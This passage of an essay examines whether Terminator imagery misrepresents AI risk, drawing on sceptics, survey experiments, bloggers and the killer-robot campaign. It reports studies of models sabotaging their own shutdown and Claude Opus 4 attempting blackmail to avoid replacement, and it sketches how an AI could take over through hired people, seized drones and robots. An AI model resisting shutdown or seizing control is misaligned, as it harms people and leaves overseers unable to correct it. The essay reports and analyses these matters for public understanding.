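The Next Web (2019) read the Terminator films in much the same way, as a case of "misaligned objectives" in a system that people had built to safeguard the world. It noted that the T-800, the robot Schwarzenegger plays, had become the symbol of fears about AI, while the robots' reason for wanting to destroy humanity was often forgotten. Piper and Harris were therefore wrong to say that these films portray loathing or spontaneous malice, though both are common in other science fiction.

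This defence of the films makes the pictures harder to defend. Skynet is software with access to weapons, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute fears, but a still of the cyborg shows only the machine and not the software that sent it. Someone who remembers the plot can fill in the rest, but someone who sees only a metal skull with bared teeth and red eyes is more likely to assume malice.

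Self-preservation can be an instinct or a means to some other end, and the films don't settle which drives Skynet. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun treated it as an instinct. They argued that animals have this instinct because they evolved, and that AI systems did not evolve. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the selfish machine*, quotes LeCun's conclusion that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled". The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar objection in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026). He describes HAL pleading "I'm afraid, Dave" as the astronaut disconnects it, and writes that many science-fiction nightmares depend on AIs that develop "a humanlike drive to survival".

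These objections work well against a frightened HAL. They don't apply to the instrumental motive, which requires neither fear nor evolution, only a task that the system cannot finish if it is switched off. Whether systems with ordinary tasks will reason like this depends on how developers train them, and neither film can show that.

VICE, citing NBC News, reports that Palisade Research and other AI safety groups found models that sometimes sabotaged their own shutdown, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail its engineer when it learned it would be replaced. Palisade's researchers call this a "survival drive", meaning that a system puts its continued existence first in order to complete its tasks. Futurism's *Drive to Survive* cautions against treating such drives like biological ones, and suggests that the models were probably repeating patterns from their training data and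 following instructions badly. Neither explanation requires the model to hate anyone, and the models had no bodies. Researchers set up these situations deliberately, so the results don't show how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use.

### Armed drones and humanoid robots

The Future of Life Institute still counts whether to develop lethal autonomous weapons among the real controversies about AI, and its reading list includes an e-book with a "Terminator" scenario "that's more plausible than the movie version". Armed drones already exist, so an account of AI danger that ruled out every threat from physical machines would be as misleading as the skull.

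Yet the Terminator is a poor picture of these weapons too. Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, found red-eyed humanoids illustrating articles about autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. Some outlets add a caption admitting that killer robots do not look like this. She cites Stuart Russell's objection that the Terminator makes a technology already in use look like a matter for the future. She also writes that armed forces mostly plan to have people work with AI, for example in data analysis and decision support, and that pictures of machines turning on their creators distract from the people who choose to build and use those machines. Realistic photographs have problems as well, since articles about autonomous weapons often show the American MQ-9 Reaper drone, which isn't one.

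A drone that kills on a commander's orders raises questions about the conduct of war. It becomes part of a catastrophic AI risk claim if an AI takes control of it or if commanders can't call it back, as in Christiano's example of the ignored order. The more weapons run on networked software, the fewer an AI would have to build. According to VICE, military AI so far seemed more of an analytical tool than a decision-maker. But advice can be dangerous too. VICE cites a Politico report on Stanford tests in which almost all the chatbots preferred to escalate crises, even as far as launching nuclear weapons. A general who took such advice could start a nuclear war even if no robots were involved.

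Humanoid robots are harder to dismiss than when the institute wrote its page. By 2025, companies such as Tesla in the United States and Unitree in China were building them. They add little to the early stages of a takeover, because an AI that can hire people or seize drones doesn't need armed humanoids. They matter more afterwards. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* argues that a fully general AI "would not be just software", since it could defend itself against its makers and perhaps even run and protect an entire robotic industry.

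If an AI with an instrumental motive killed everyone, it would lose the people who run the power stations that supply its electricity. It would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until machines could do their work. The robots in this scenario would mostly do maintenance, and those with human proportions would fit into workplaces designed for people. Better humanoids could shorten the wait, although purpose-built machines might do the same jobs without legs or a face.

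## The case that the pictures make a doubtful danger look real

Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk dislike pictures of killer robots because they expect them to frighten readers into believing in a doubtful danger. This complaint combines a judgement that the catastrophe is remote or impossible with a prediction that the pictures make readers more afraid of it. New AI systems can lead a sceptic to abandon the judgement without affecting the prediction. Something like that happened to Yoshua Bengio, who was a sceptic when the BBC interviewed him in 2019.

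### Four researchers and a new Terminator film

Four AI researchers discussed the Terminator series in BBC News' *Why Terminator*, published the week *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out. One was Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He said the films did not fit how researchers built AI systems or would build them in the foreseeable future. He thought superintelligence was very far off, and that fundamental obstacles might keep machines from getting much beyond human intelligence. He said the best systems of the day could not even have controlled the body of a mouse.

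The BBC's reporter compared the series with *Jaws*, which influenced many people's opinions of sharks in ways that science didn't support, and wrote that apocalyptic films could create misplaced fears of an all-powerful AI. Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook in London, said, "The reality is, that's not going to happen." He thought it was unrealistic to expect an AI with general abilities soon, because progress still came as specific skills in controlled domains. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had recently left Amazon, thought that "computers and statistics" was a better name for much of what people called AI.

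Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, worried about harms already under way, saying AI was helping people destroy democracies and corrupt the rule of law. Bengio, too, thought people should worry more about how humans abuse the power AI gives them. Still, Lawrence said the film might make people think about what future wars will look like, and Bryson thought it was good to get them thinking about autonomous weapons.

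The reporter also complained that news outlets had repeatedly put Terminator stills on stories about "relatively incremental breakthroughs". Bryson said she skipped over them like adverts, and Lawrence said he assumed they were clickbait. The skull made these two readers distrust or ignore the article, rather than fear AI or disbelieve a warning.

Bryson wanted journalists to show the cubicles where people at firms such as Google and Facebook develop AI. She objected that the press treated AI like something dug out of the ground or found on Mars, when it is a technology that people use to do things. Such pictures would remind readers that people make AI, but wouldn't show whether it is dangerous.

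The reporter thought she had a point, then asked readers whether they would honestly have clicked on the story without a killer-robot photo. The story had two Terminator pictures, along with portraits of Bengio, Lawrence and Bryson. The question is fair, but the reporter gave no figures on clicks, and the story was about a Terminator film, the one kind of AI story that a Terminator still illustrates accurately. Anyone who clicked because of the robot would also have gone on to read Grefenstette's reassurance, so a frightening picture on a sceptical article could leave its readers calmer than before.

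### How Bengio changed his mind

By 2023 Bengio was warning of catastrophe himself. He explained the change that August in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about misalignment, but thought the danger was far in the future.

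When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 reasoned better, and he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and training. He had also been working on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

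Bengio's account matches what David Krueger wrote about colleagues who dismissed the danger without knowing the arguments. Bengio supervised Krueger's master's degree, but he said in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”* that he hadn't paid much attention to his student's worries because he thought the danger was too far away for anyone to do much about. Five or ten years earlier, he said, he might have answered that researchers would simply build smarter machines to do what people want. He guessed, laughing, that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to the question had risen from 0.1 per cent to perhaps 5 per cent.

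Bengio also began to object when other people called the danger science fiction. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that nuclear power and spaceflight were science fiction too, until people achieved them. He thought that neither ridiculing a view as science fiction nor being certain of doom was compatible with an open mind. In a 2024 interview that Turner wrote up for Live Science as *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don't regulate AI*, he said, "People always say these risks are science fiction, but they're not." By September 2026, he was describing recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI (Bengio 2026, *AI Is at a Turning Point*). That November, CBS News quoted him in the title of *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

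Only part of his 2019 complaint still holds after this change. He has dropped the claim that superintelligence is very far off. The mouse no longer matters either, because he now agrees with the Future of Life Institute that a dangerous AI wouldn't need a body. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he writes that an AI that mastered "language but not robotics" could wreak havoc, for instance by paying organised criminals. Grefenstette's reason for thinking general AI unrealistic also looked much weaker once a single chatbot could converse, write and program.

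He told Turner that the two major risks of superintelligence were that humans would use it to set up a worldwide dictatorship and that humans would lose control of it. In 2019 he had treated abuse by humans, rather than loss of control, as the thing to worry about.

His remaining objection is that the Terminator films misrepresent how AI works, and he doesn't extend it to all films. He refers readers of the FAQ to *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film about a defence computer, to illustrate how hard it is to guarantee that a machine understands what people ask of it. His objection to the cyborg now supports the complaint that such pictures show the wrong danger, and no longer the view that they exaggerate a remote one.

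Editors still put robots near Bengio's warnings. Turner's interview included a photograph of Ameca, a humanoid robot, although the dangers Bengio described were cyberattacks, biological weapons, persuasion and systems that copy themselves. In a September 2026 interview with Agence France-Presse, he said the central threat was software agents that act on their own and can "enter any company". BNN Bloomberg published the agency's report as *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) with a portrait of Bengio, but in the page's browser-tab title its staff wrote that he "fears robot mutiny".

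Journalists who try to separate him from the films can overstate the difference. *Final Destination*, an October 2025 Futurism article, contrasted *Terminator*-style scenarios with the subtler risks of misinformation and manipulation that he describes. But the same article quotes him on experiments in which AI systems, forced to choose, might let a human die to preserve their goals, a motive fairly close to Skynet's reason for attacking.

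### Ordinary research under a menacing picture

Bryson's and Lawrence's dislike of the stills doesn't depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is. If a team improves a translation program slightly and a newspaper illustrates the result with a still of a metal skull, readers may think the team has brought extinction closer. The picture would mislead them about the research even if extinction were a serious possibility for other reasons.

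Roboticists whose work tabloids have illustrated with red-eyed monsters, such as Rodney Brooks, have a slightly different complaint. Their machines do have bodies, so a robot is the right subject, but the gun and the scowl defame their work. A photograph of the actual robot would solve this problem, but a picture of a server room would not.

In 2022, a Google employee claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. LaMDA was software, so there was no robot to photograph. The story's most common pictures were of the Terminator, according to Chubb and Çetin, two advisers to the Better Images of AI project who discussed the coverage on a London School of Economics blog. These pictures added a body and an intention to kill, neither of which follows from a program having feelings.

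Chubb and Çetin argue that such pictures can "suggest the presence of robots where there are none". They also say that a picture of a sentient robot hides the accountability of the people who develop the technology, and that it could sow fear. They neither count the LaMDA pictures nor measure readers' reactions, so their claim about fear rests on their own judgement. Universities, like newspapers, teach the public to expect a robot. Chubb and Çetin point out that universities put humanoid robots in their hallways at open days and use similar imagery in marketing.

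Many other academics share their judgement. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences, literature and other fields in the summer of 2020. The scholars described the common stories about AI as extreme. In the optimistic ones, AI solves intractable problems almost by magic, and in the frightening ones it becomes superintelligent and takes over, or threatens people's jobs and safety. All of the scholars agreed that this polarisation was unhelpful, and almost all blamed hype from the media, science-fiction writers or large technology companies. They saw a lack of stories about what ordinary people might want from AI, such as help with heating or watering the lawn.

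Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a professional community's beliefs about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Scholars who spend their careers correcting misconceptions will meet many of them and may overestimate how common they are. The interviews show that the complaint was widespread among these academics before ChatGPT, but they cannot show that the public was frightened.

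Researchers who study military AI find their work associated with these pictures even when they write about logistics. Nadibaidze, who studies autonomous weapons, partly blames the phrase "killer robots", which both academics and journalists use and which seems to encourage the familiar pictures. She and her colleagues try to avoid such images on their project's blog, but she says researchers often have no say in the pictures on their own books and articles. In April 2024 she attended a conference in Vienna where diplomats and academics met to discuss regulating autonomous weapons, and a cut-out of a metallic robot stood at the entrance.

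Nadibaidze would rather see pictures of the people who build and use these systems and the soldiers and civilians they might affect, including photographs of destroyed homes. Such pictures could be more upsetting than a robot, so she seems to object to the robot more for hiding the people responsible than for exaggerating the danger. She also reports that many outlets have switched to realistic photographs of soldiers, drones and jets, which suggests that editors can change their habits when suitable pictures are available.

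### A Hollywood plot and a limited supply of attention

The sceptics' fullest argument about science fiction concerns the plot more than the pictures. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, answered the extinction statement of May 2023 and called the scenario "a well-known Hollywood plotline". Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three are academics at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. They thought the plot was so familiar that ChatGPT's release had set off "a frenzy of concern" about it.

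They consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, for biological reasons. In their account, one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its climate or habitat. They argue that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips, and a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve its suppliers. People also control how much AI affects the climate. They also write that "AI cannot physically hunt us." The Terminator hunts people throughout its film, so on their view the picture vividly reminds readers of the least plausible part of the danger.

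The essay's argument has a gap when an AI acts through people. Richards and colleagues concede that an AI with control of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, but reply that governments can refuse to build such systems. They also consider that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons. They propose training people and developing software to resist manipulation now, as companies already do against fraudulent emails. That would help if a superintelligence manipulated people the way today's swindlers do. But Bengio worries about an AI that persuades better than any human, and an AI might not need to deceive criminals it hired.

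Richards and colleagues argue against giving the danger priority because governments pass only so many laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to attend to. They point out that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet countries spend little on deflecting one because climate change is more pressing. In the same way, they would put surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers ahead of a rogue superintelligence. They don't want all research on extinction to stop, and they accept that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' and the public's attention to safety, but they fear that such an emotive subject could backfire.

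To show that a catastrophe does not require superintelligence, they themselves cite a film, *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine sets off its bombs according to simple instructions on a tape.

In *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2023) gave an example of fiction passing for fact. Several news outlets reported that a military drone had attacked its operator after deciding that he stood in the way of its objective. The attack was then said to have been a simulation, but no simulation had taken place either. An Air Force colonel had mistakenly described a thought experiment as real. Olson expected the story to linger anyway, because it triggered deep cultural fears of runaway gods and machines.

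This is the sceptics' strongest case, since journalists believed in an event that never took place, and its likeness to a film plot may have helped. But the story spread as a claim in words, and a picture of a skull would have played at most a minor part. The colonel's drone was imaginary, but it had the kind of instrumental motive that people who warn of misalignment are trying to explain, so the false report described their fear fairly accurately.

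Olson, like Michael Serazio, thought that talk of extinction helps to sell AI, and that vague warnings let buyers imagine its abilities are unlimited. She also thought such talk draws attention away from rules that would cost the companies money, such as the European Union's plan to make OpenAI disclose the copyrighted material behind ChatGPT. She described a crisis of funding and attention in AI ethics after Google fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had written about biases in language models, and Microsoft and Twitter dismantled their ethics teams. She urged readers to resist "the distractions of science fiction" and demand transparency. But the firings weaken the case that talk of extinction caused this crisis. By her own account, the companies had begun to turn against ethics researchers because of what those researchers found, and the Gebru dispute came before the extinction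 warnings of 2023.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a newer, academic version of the argument that is more specific about policy. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims without adequate support. Some papers defined a dangerous AI as one that becomes sentient or aware of its own mortality, which is closer to HAL 9000 than to the instrumental motive. Bareis and colleagues write that scenarios resembling science-fiction blockbusters increasingly shape policy. Their examples include a California bill on catastrophic harms, which the governor rejected, and the European Commission's choice of Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. They do not say that a film influenced either the bill or the appointment, and Bengio, who disliked the Terminator films, had given quite different reasons for his fears.

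Their sample also limits what they can conclude. They searched only two databases of academic journals, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Weak arguments in journals don't show that the stronger arguments fail, though they may still matter to regulators, who could take peer review as a guarantee.

### Testing the distraction claim

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosophical article *Big bang, low bar* quotes this as an example of critics who want to set aside the question of extinction. Their claim that one worry displaces the other is empirical. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), anyone who thinks extinction talk distracts by feeding hype has to show that it caused the hype and that the hype reduced attention to current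 harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investment, which then gave people more reason to worry about extinction. The paper does allow that executives who resist regulation and argue for policing themselves could draw attention away from current harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested whether the displacement happens in people's minds. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

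The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening texts, one group on AI's existential threats, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

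The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the third study, the increase was smaller and not clearly different from zero, and every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

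One result gave the sceptics some support. In the second study, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. After adjustment, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found no such drop, but it had no British participants, so it could not repeat the second study in full.

When Hoes announced the results, she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom", which suggests that she was not trying to please those who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls the phrase obnoxious but argues that any bias it revealed would have pushed Hoes towards the opposite finding. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she concluded more carefully that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense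 of alertness to present problems.

The experiments support the sceptics' fear that reading about extinction makes it seem more possible, but they also show that readers go on worrying about everything else, which weakens the sceptics' case. Participants read only headlines and opening texts in a sober newspaper's style, without pictures, so the results don't show whether a picture of a metal skull would have raised belief further or lowered it.

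The experiments also don't cover the institutions that most concern Richards and colleagues. A participant can worry about two things at once, but a legislature that spends a month on extinction can't spend that month on other harms. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the results as evidence that the warnings don't simply distract individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could study these effects by comparing how many hearings, grants and staff went to each kind of harm before and after the warnings of 2023. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. It adds that treating AI as if it had a mind may contribute by making speculative agents vivid, though how much it contributes still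 needs testing.

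## The case that familiar films give audiences a way in

In March 2022 skluug argued that the fear people get from *The Terminator* is sound, contrary to what sceptics think, and that people who warn about AI throw away an advantage whenever they deny that their warnings resemble the film. On this view, a speaker can use a film the audience already knows to explain an unfamiliar claim.

### Two ideas the audience already has

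skluug's case for worrying about AI has two steps. People may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. The blogger considers both statements at least plausible, and thinks this is why so many popular stories use them. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* has met both. A stranger who hears about AI risk and asks whether it is like the film has therefore grasped the main point, and a speaker who says no is telling them to let go of it. skluug thinks this makes people feel "stupid, uncertain, and alienated". The speaker then has to win them over to the same two ideas without the story that made them easy to grasp.

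The film also conveys the stakes quickly. Skluug thinks the most important point to get across is that AI risk matters a great deal, and comparing it to a famous film in which machines almost wipe out humanity makes that point in one sentence. The blogger finds it odd that one of the best-known threats in fiction is also among the most neglected in reality, and suspects that people deal with this by convincing themselves that the fictional and real threats have nothing in common.

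The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who know a story also accept its ideas. skluug infers what people believe from the popularity of the plot, but audiences also enjoy films about ghosts, and they may accept a film's premise only while they are watching. The film also leaves out the part of the claim that is hardest to explain, which is why engineers who chose a system's purpose would end up with one that had other purposes. In the film, the network "got smart" and saw people as a threat. Someone who starts from Skynet has a rough idea of misalignment but still needs an explanation of how it could happen.

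skluug claimed no expertise and did not know how much wider awareness would help to solve the problem.

### A cigarette company instead

On the podcast where Kelsey Piper rejected *The Terminator* as a comparison, she offered Philip Morris, the cigarette company, as a better one. The blogger skluug explained in a follow-up post that the first post had been arguing against this view. skluug thought the threats to humanity's existence looked far more like *The Terminator* than like Philip Morris.

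The comparison between AI developers and cigarette companies is partly right. A cigarette company profits from a harmful product and has reasons to play down the harm, much like a developer that releases an unsafe model to keep up with a rival. Governments also know how to tax, label and sue such a company. But a cigarette has no goals and cannot resist being taken off the shelves. Someone with only that comparison in mind would expect the harm to build up slowly enough for courts and regulators to respond, which people who warn of extinction deny.

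In the follow-up, skluug also conceded that it had been too idealistic to call denials of the likeness dishonest, since likeness is subjective and busy people often decide within moments whether an idea is worth considering. The blogger had meant the comparison to cover only misalignment, and accepted that the film is a poor guide to other AI dangers such as mass surveillance. skluug thought the most glaring hole in the comparison was the prominence of killer robots, because a listener who hears "yes, like *Terminator*" will probably picture a humanoid robot trampling on human skulls, when they should ideally think of researchers trying to solve a technical problem.

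Much of the remaining disagreement was about the audience. One reader argued that machine-learning engineers and policy officials matter most, and that their jobs reward practical people, whom a film will put off. skluug was thinking of voters. If making AI safe required very large public spending, voters would have to understand the reason for it, as many people now understand climate change. The blogger added that some experts may avoid the field because their friends and families would find the work strange, and that one listener who suddenly sees the size of the problem may be worth more than ten who find the speaker reasonable.

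Another reader, who had often explained AI risk to people, reported that the film seldom made the danger seem less plausible to them and often made it feel more real. He said most easily set aside the time travel, especially if he pointed out at once how the film differed from the risk he was describing. Piper had the opposite experience. Both accounts are impressions of conversations with listeners the speakers chose themselves.

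### Yglesias's condition

In Slow Boring in April 2022, Matthew Yglesias took up skluug's argument, on the condition that the speaker point to Skynet and leave out the androids. He illustrated this with an invented conversation between an AI safety researcher and a man who has just asked what the researcher does for a living.

The researcher first says that his team develops and tests ways to make sure that highly intelligent future computers don't pursue goals that would destroy humanity. The other man asks whether that is like *The Terminator*, and the researcher says it basically is. He means the part where Skynet, which is supposed to plan the country's defence, concludes that humanity is the real threat, not the androids roaming the streets with shotguns. The man says it sounds weird. The researcher agrees, but insists that the films were pointing at something serious. He adds that blowing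 up the company, as Sarah Connor tries to do, wouldn't work because nobody can kill every computer scientist in the world. He ends by recommending Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

In this conversation the listener brings up the film, so the researcher never has to compare his own work to an action movie. The plain description also comes first, so the listener has already heard about goals and the film only has to give him an example. The listener still raises the objection about weirdness, as skluug would predict, but the researcher is there to answer it.

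Yglesias thought this would work as small talk and would separate the worry about catastrophe from other issues in AI ethics, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. But his researcher also proposes a contested policy, that people need to build powerful safe systems that can pre-empt the dangerous ones. A listener could mistake this proposal for part of the description of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think nobody should build a superintelligence, would not accept it as the lesson.

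He also argued, less convincingly, that because the Terminator films annoyed researchers who were complacent about the danger, there was good evidence that worried researchers should embrace them. But people can dislike a film for misleading the public whatever they think of the danger, as Yoshua Bengio's case shows.

Yglesias also wanted new films. He imagined a hit version of Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, whose robots must obey three laws that forbid them to harm people. Journalists could then explain why such laws would fail. For example, a robot must not let a human come to harm through inaction. A robot that took this rule literally would have to interfere constantly to prevent the slightest risks, and one that took it loosely would need human judgement to know when it applied. In this plan, people who went to see a detective story would end up reading about misalignment,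 and the film would not have to be accurate because the articles would explain its mistake. He conceded that it was not obvious to him that reaching the mass public mattered.

### Whether a still can meet the condition

Both writers defend a comparison made in words, and a still of the cyborg by itself fails Yglesias's condition. A caption could help. An editor might write under the metal skull that the machine in the film is a tool of a computer network, and that the network's refusal to be switched off is what worries researchers. Or the article could open with the likeness and its limits, so that the picture raised the listener's question and the text gave the researcher's reply. Either would meet the condition. LADbible's caption about a robot army did the reverse. And where a newspaper mentions the danger only in passing, a reader who sees the skull and asks "like *The Terminator*?"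 will get no answer.

Captions also don't reach readers who see only a thumbnail and a headline on a phone. These readers miss the first paragraph too, and an entry point would matter most to them.

skluug's ideal image of researchers at work resembles the office cubicles that Joanna Bryson wanted newspapers to show. It would meet Yglesias's condition, since there would be no android to exclude. But it gives up the instant recognition that made the film attractive as an entry point. Few people would stop at a photograph of an office and think of the end of the world.

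### What two films did for asteroid defence

skluug's precedent for fiction that helped a cause is the search for dangerous asteroids. The blogger quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, on the comet that struck Jupiter and on two films about impacts with Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. Ord says that the films made a splash with the public and coincided with political support.

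In the full interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the films play a smaller part than in the passage skluug quotes. Just before that passage, Ord says the scientists had already gone to Congress and won bipartisan support for a search programme. The comet and the films then helped to "cement public interest".

The dates fit that order. Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter in July 1994. In June 1995 a working group of astronomers recommended that NASA find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. Chapman (1998), in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, traces the goal NASA had recently adopted to that group's report. So the target was nearly three years old when *Deep Impact* opened in May 1998.

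NASA was also already spending more on the asteroid search. On 21 May 1998, the day of a congressional hearing on the danger, the Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* reported that NASA was spending $3 million that year, twice its earlier budget but about $1 million less than astronomers had recommended. *Deep Impact* had been in cinemas for less than two weeks, and *Armageddon* had not yet opened. After a meeting of researchers in March, NASA was also considering proposals for an office to coordinate the search. When it announced the office, its science director Carl Pilcher said that NASA needed "a more formal focusing" of its tracking and of its communication with researchers.

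Films advertise for months before they open, so the publicity may have encouraged politicians to hold the hearing or made NASA more eager to appear active. But there had also been an asteroid scare in the news. In March 1998 astronomers warned that an asteroid could pass within 40,000 kilometres of Earth in 2028, then revised the distance to 950,000 kilometres within a day. The Space Review credits the comet with starting serious policy work at every level of government. That is a later start than Ord gives, but The Space Review does not credit the films either.

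Politicians used the films afterwards. At a later hearing, SpaceNews reports, Representative Anthony Weiner argued that if Hollywood could spend $100 million on a summer film, the government could give NASA the means to prevent a real disaster. He called *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* flops, though both had made a great deal of money, and contrasted them with a threat that was "real". Ed Weiler, a NASA official, disagreed with him and told the hearing that it was premature to extend the search to smaller objects.

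The search itself succeeded. Bolden said in *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing* that NASA had catalogued about 95 per cent of the large objects.

Ord was "not that optimistic" that other causes could repeat this. He thought the asteroid researchers had been lucky with the comet and the films. Robert Wiblin, one of his interviewers, suggested it also helped that one country could afford the search and that the damage from a falling rock is hard to deny. The other interviewer, Arden Koehler, pointed out that AI and engineered diseases already had films and media attention. That counts against skluug's use of the example. *The Terminator* had been famous for 38 years when the blogger complained that hardly anyone was trying to prevent the danger. If a film were enough, a prevention programme would have started long before then. Asteroid defence had a modest budget,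 a target against which astronomers could measure their progress, and a real collision that people watched through telescopes. The July 2026 break-in by AI agents is more like the comet than the films, because it actually happened.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at about one in 10,000 per century, and the chance of a strike by an asteroid ten kilometres wide at about one in 1.5 million in an average century. Yet asteroids are much better known. Wiblin wondered whether eruptions make a worse plot, because nobody can fly out and blow them up. Ord admitted he had a little trouble taking supervolcanoes seriously, partly because the name sounded "a bit comic book". If they are right, a danger that makes a good plot gets more attention than its probability justifies, and a silly name can put off even an expert who accepts the science.

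### The campaign against killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to deal with *The Terminator* before most people who warn about AI did. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants such weapons banned. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, interviewed its leading advocates and attended its events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She did the study because scholars often claimed that popular culture affects global policy but seldom checked the claim by observation.

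While working on it, Carpenter noted on a blog that journalists and independent bloggers were doing most of the science-fiction framing and the campaign groups much less, a distinction she calls important in *Friday Nerd Blegging*. Opponents blamed the campaigners anyway. She reports on the blog Duck of Minerva that some people accused them of "Hollywood paranoia", and that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends autonomous weapons, told a conference that the coalition relied on pathos and hype. At the same conference another expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2*. So the campaign was partly blamed for pictures that other people had chosen, as Yudkowsky and Soares were in the British press.

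The campaigners made some use of fiction. Carpenter cites two short pieces from 2014 by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator. One is titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and in the other she warns that science fiction may become reality. The coalition also made a choice about what people would picture when it put "killer robots" in its name.

Carpenter found a use for the references that neither skluug nor Yglesias mentions. She wrote that their silliness can make an argument less tense, let people laugh during a heated debate, and give opponents who see the stakes very differently a sense of belonging to the same group. This helps people who are already talking to each other but does little for a newspaper reader.

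Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and watched campaign events. That method can show how campaigners think about *The Terminator* and what happens when somebody mentions it at a conference, but not whether the film's imagery draws in the public. Some readers have still cited her study as evidence that it does. Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, told a general audience that research had shown the Terminator image to be a good way to engage people in policy on killer robots, and linked to her article.

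The results of the campaign against killer robots give little support to the view that familiar films give audiences a way in. *AI is Like…*, a review of the metaphors people use for AI and their effects on policy, reports an argument that vivid accounts of injuries helped earlier campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines, while similar framings did less for the campaign against killer robots. One likely reason is that campaigners could photograph people whom landmines had already maimed, whereas killer robots, though famous, had no victims to show.

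### *Slaughterbots* and the president's film night

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell made their own fictional short film, *Slaughterbots*, which campaigners showed at a United Nations meeting on weapons in Geneva. In it, a salesman on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. The story has no cyborgs or vengeful machines. Russell appears at the end and says that the film shows the result of combining existing technologies.

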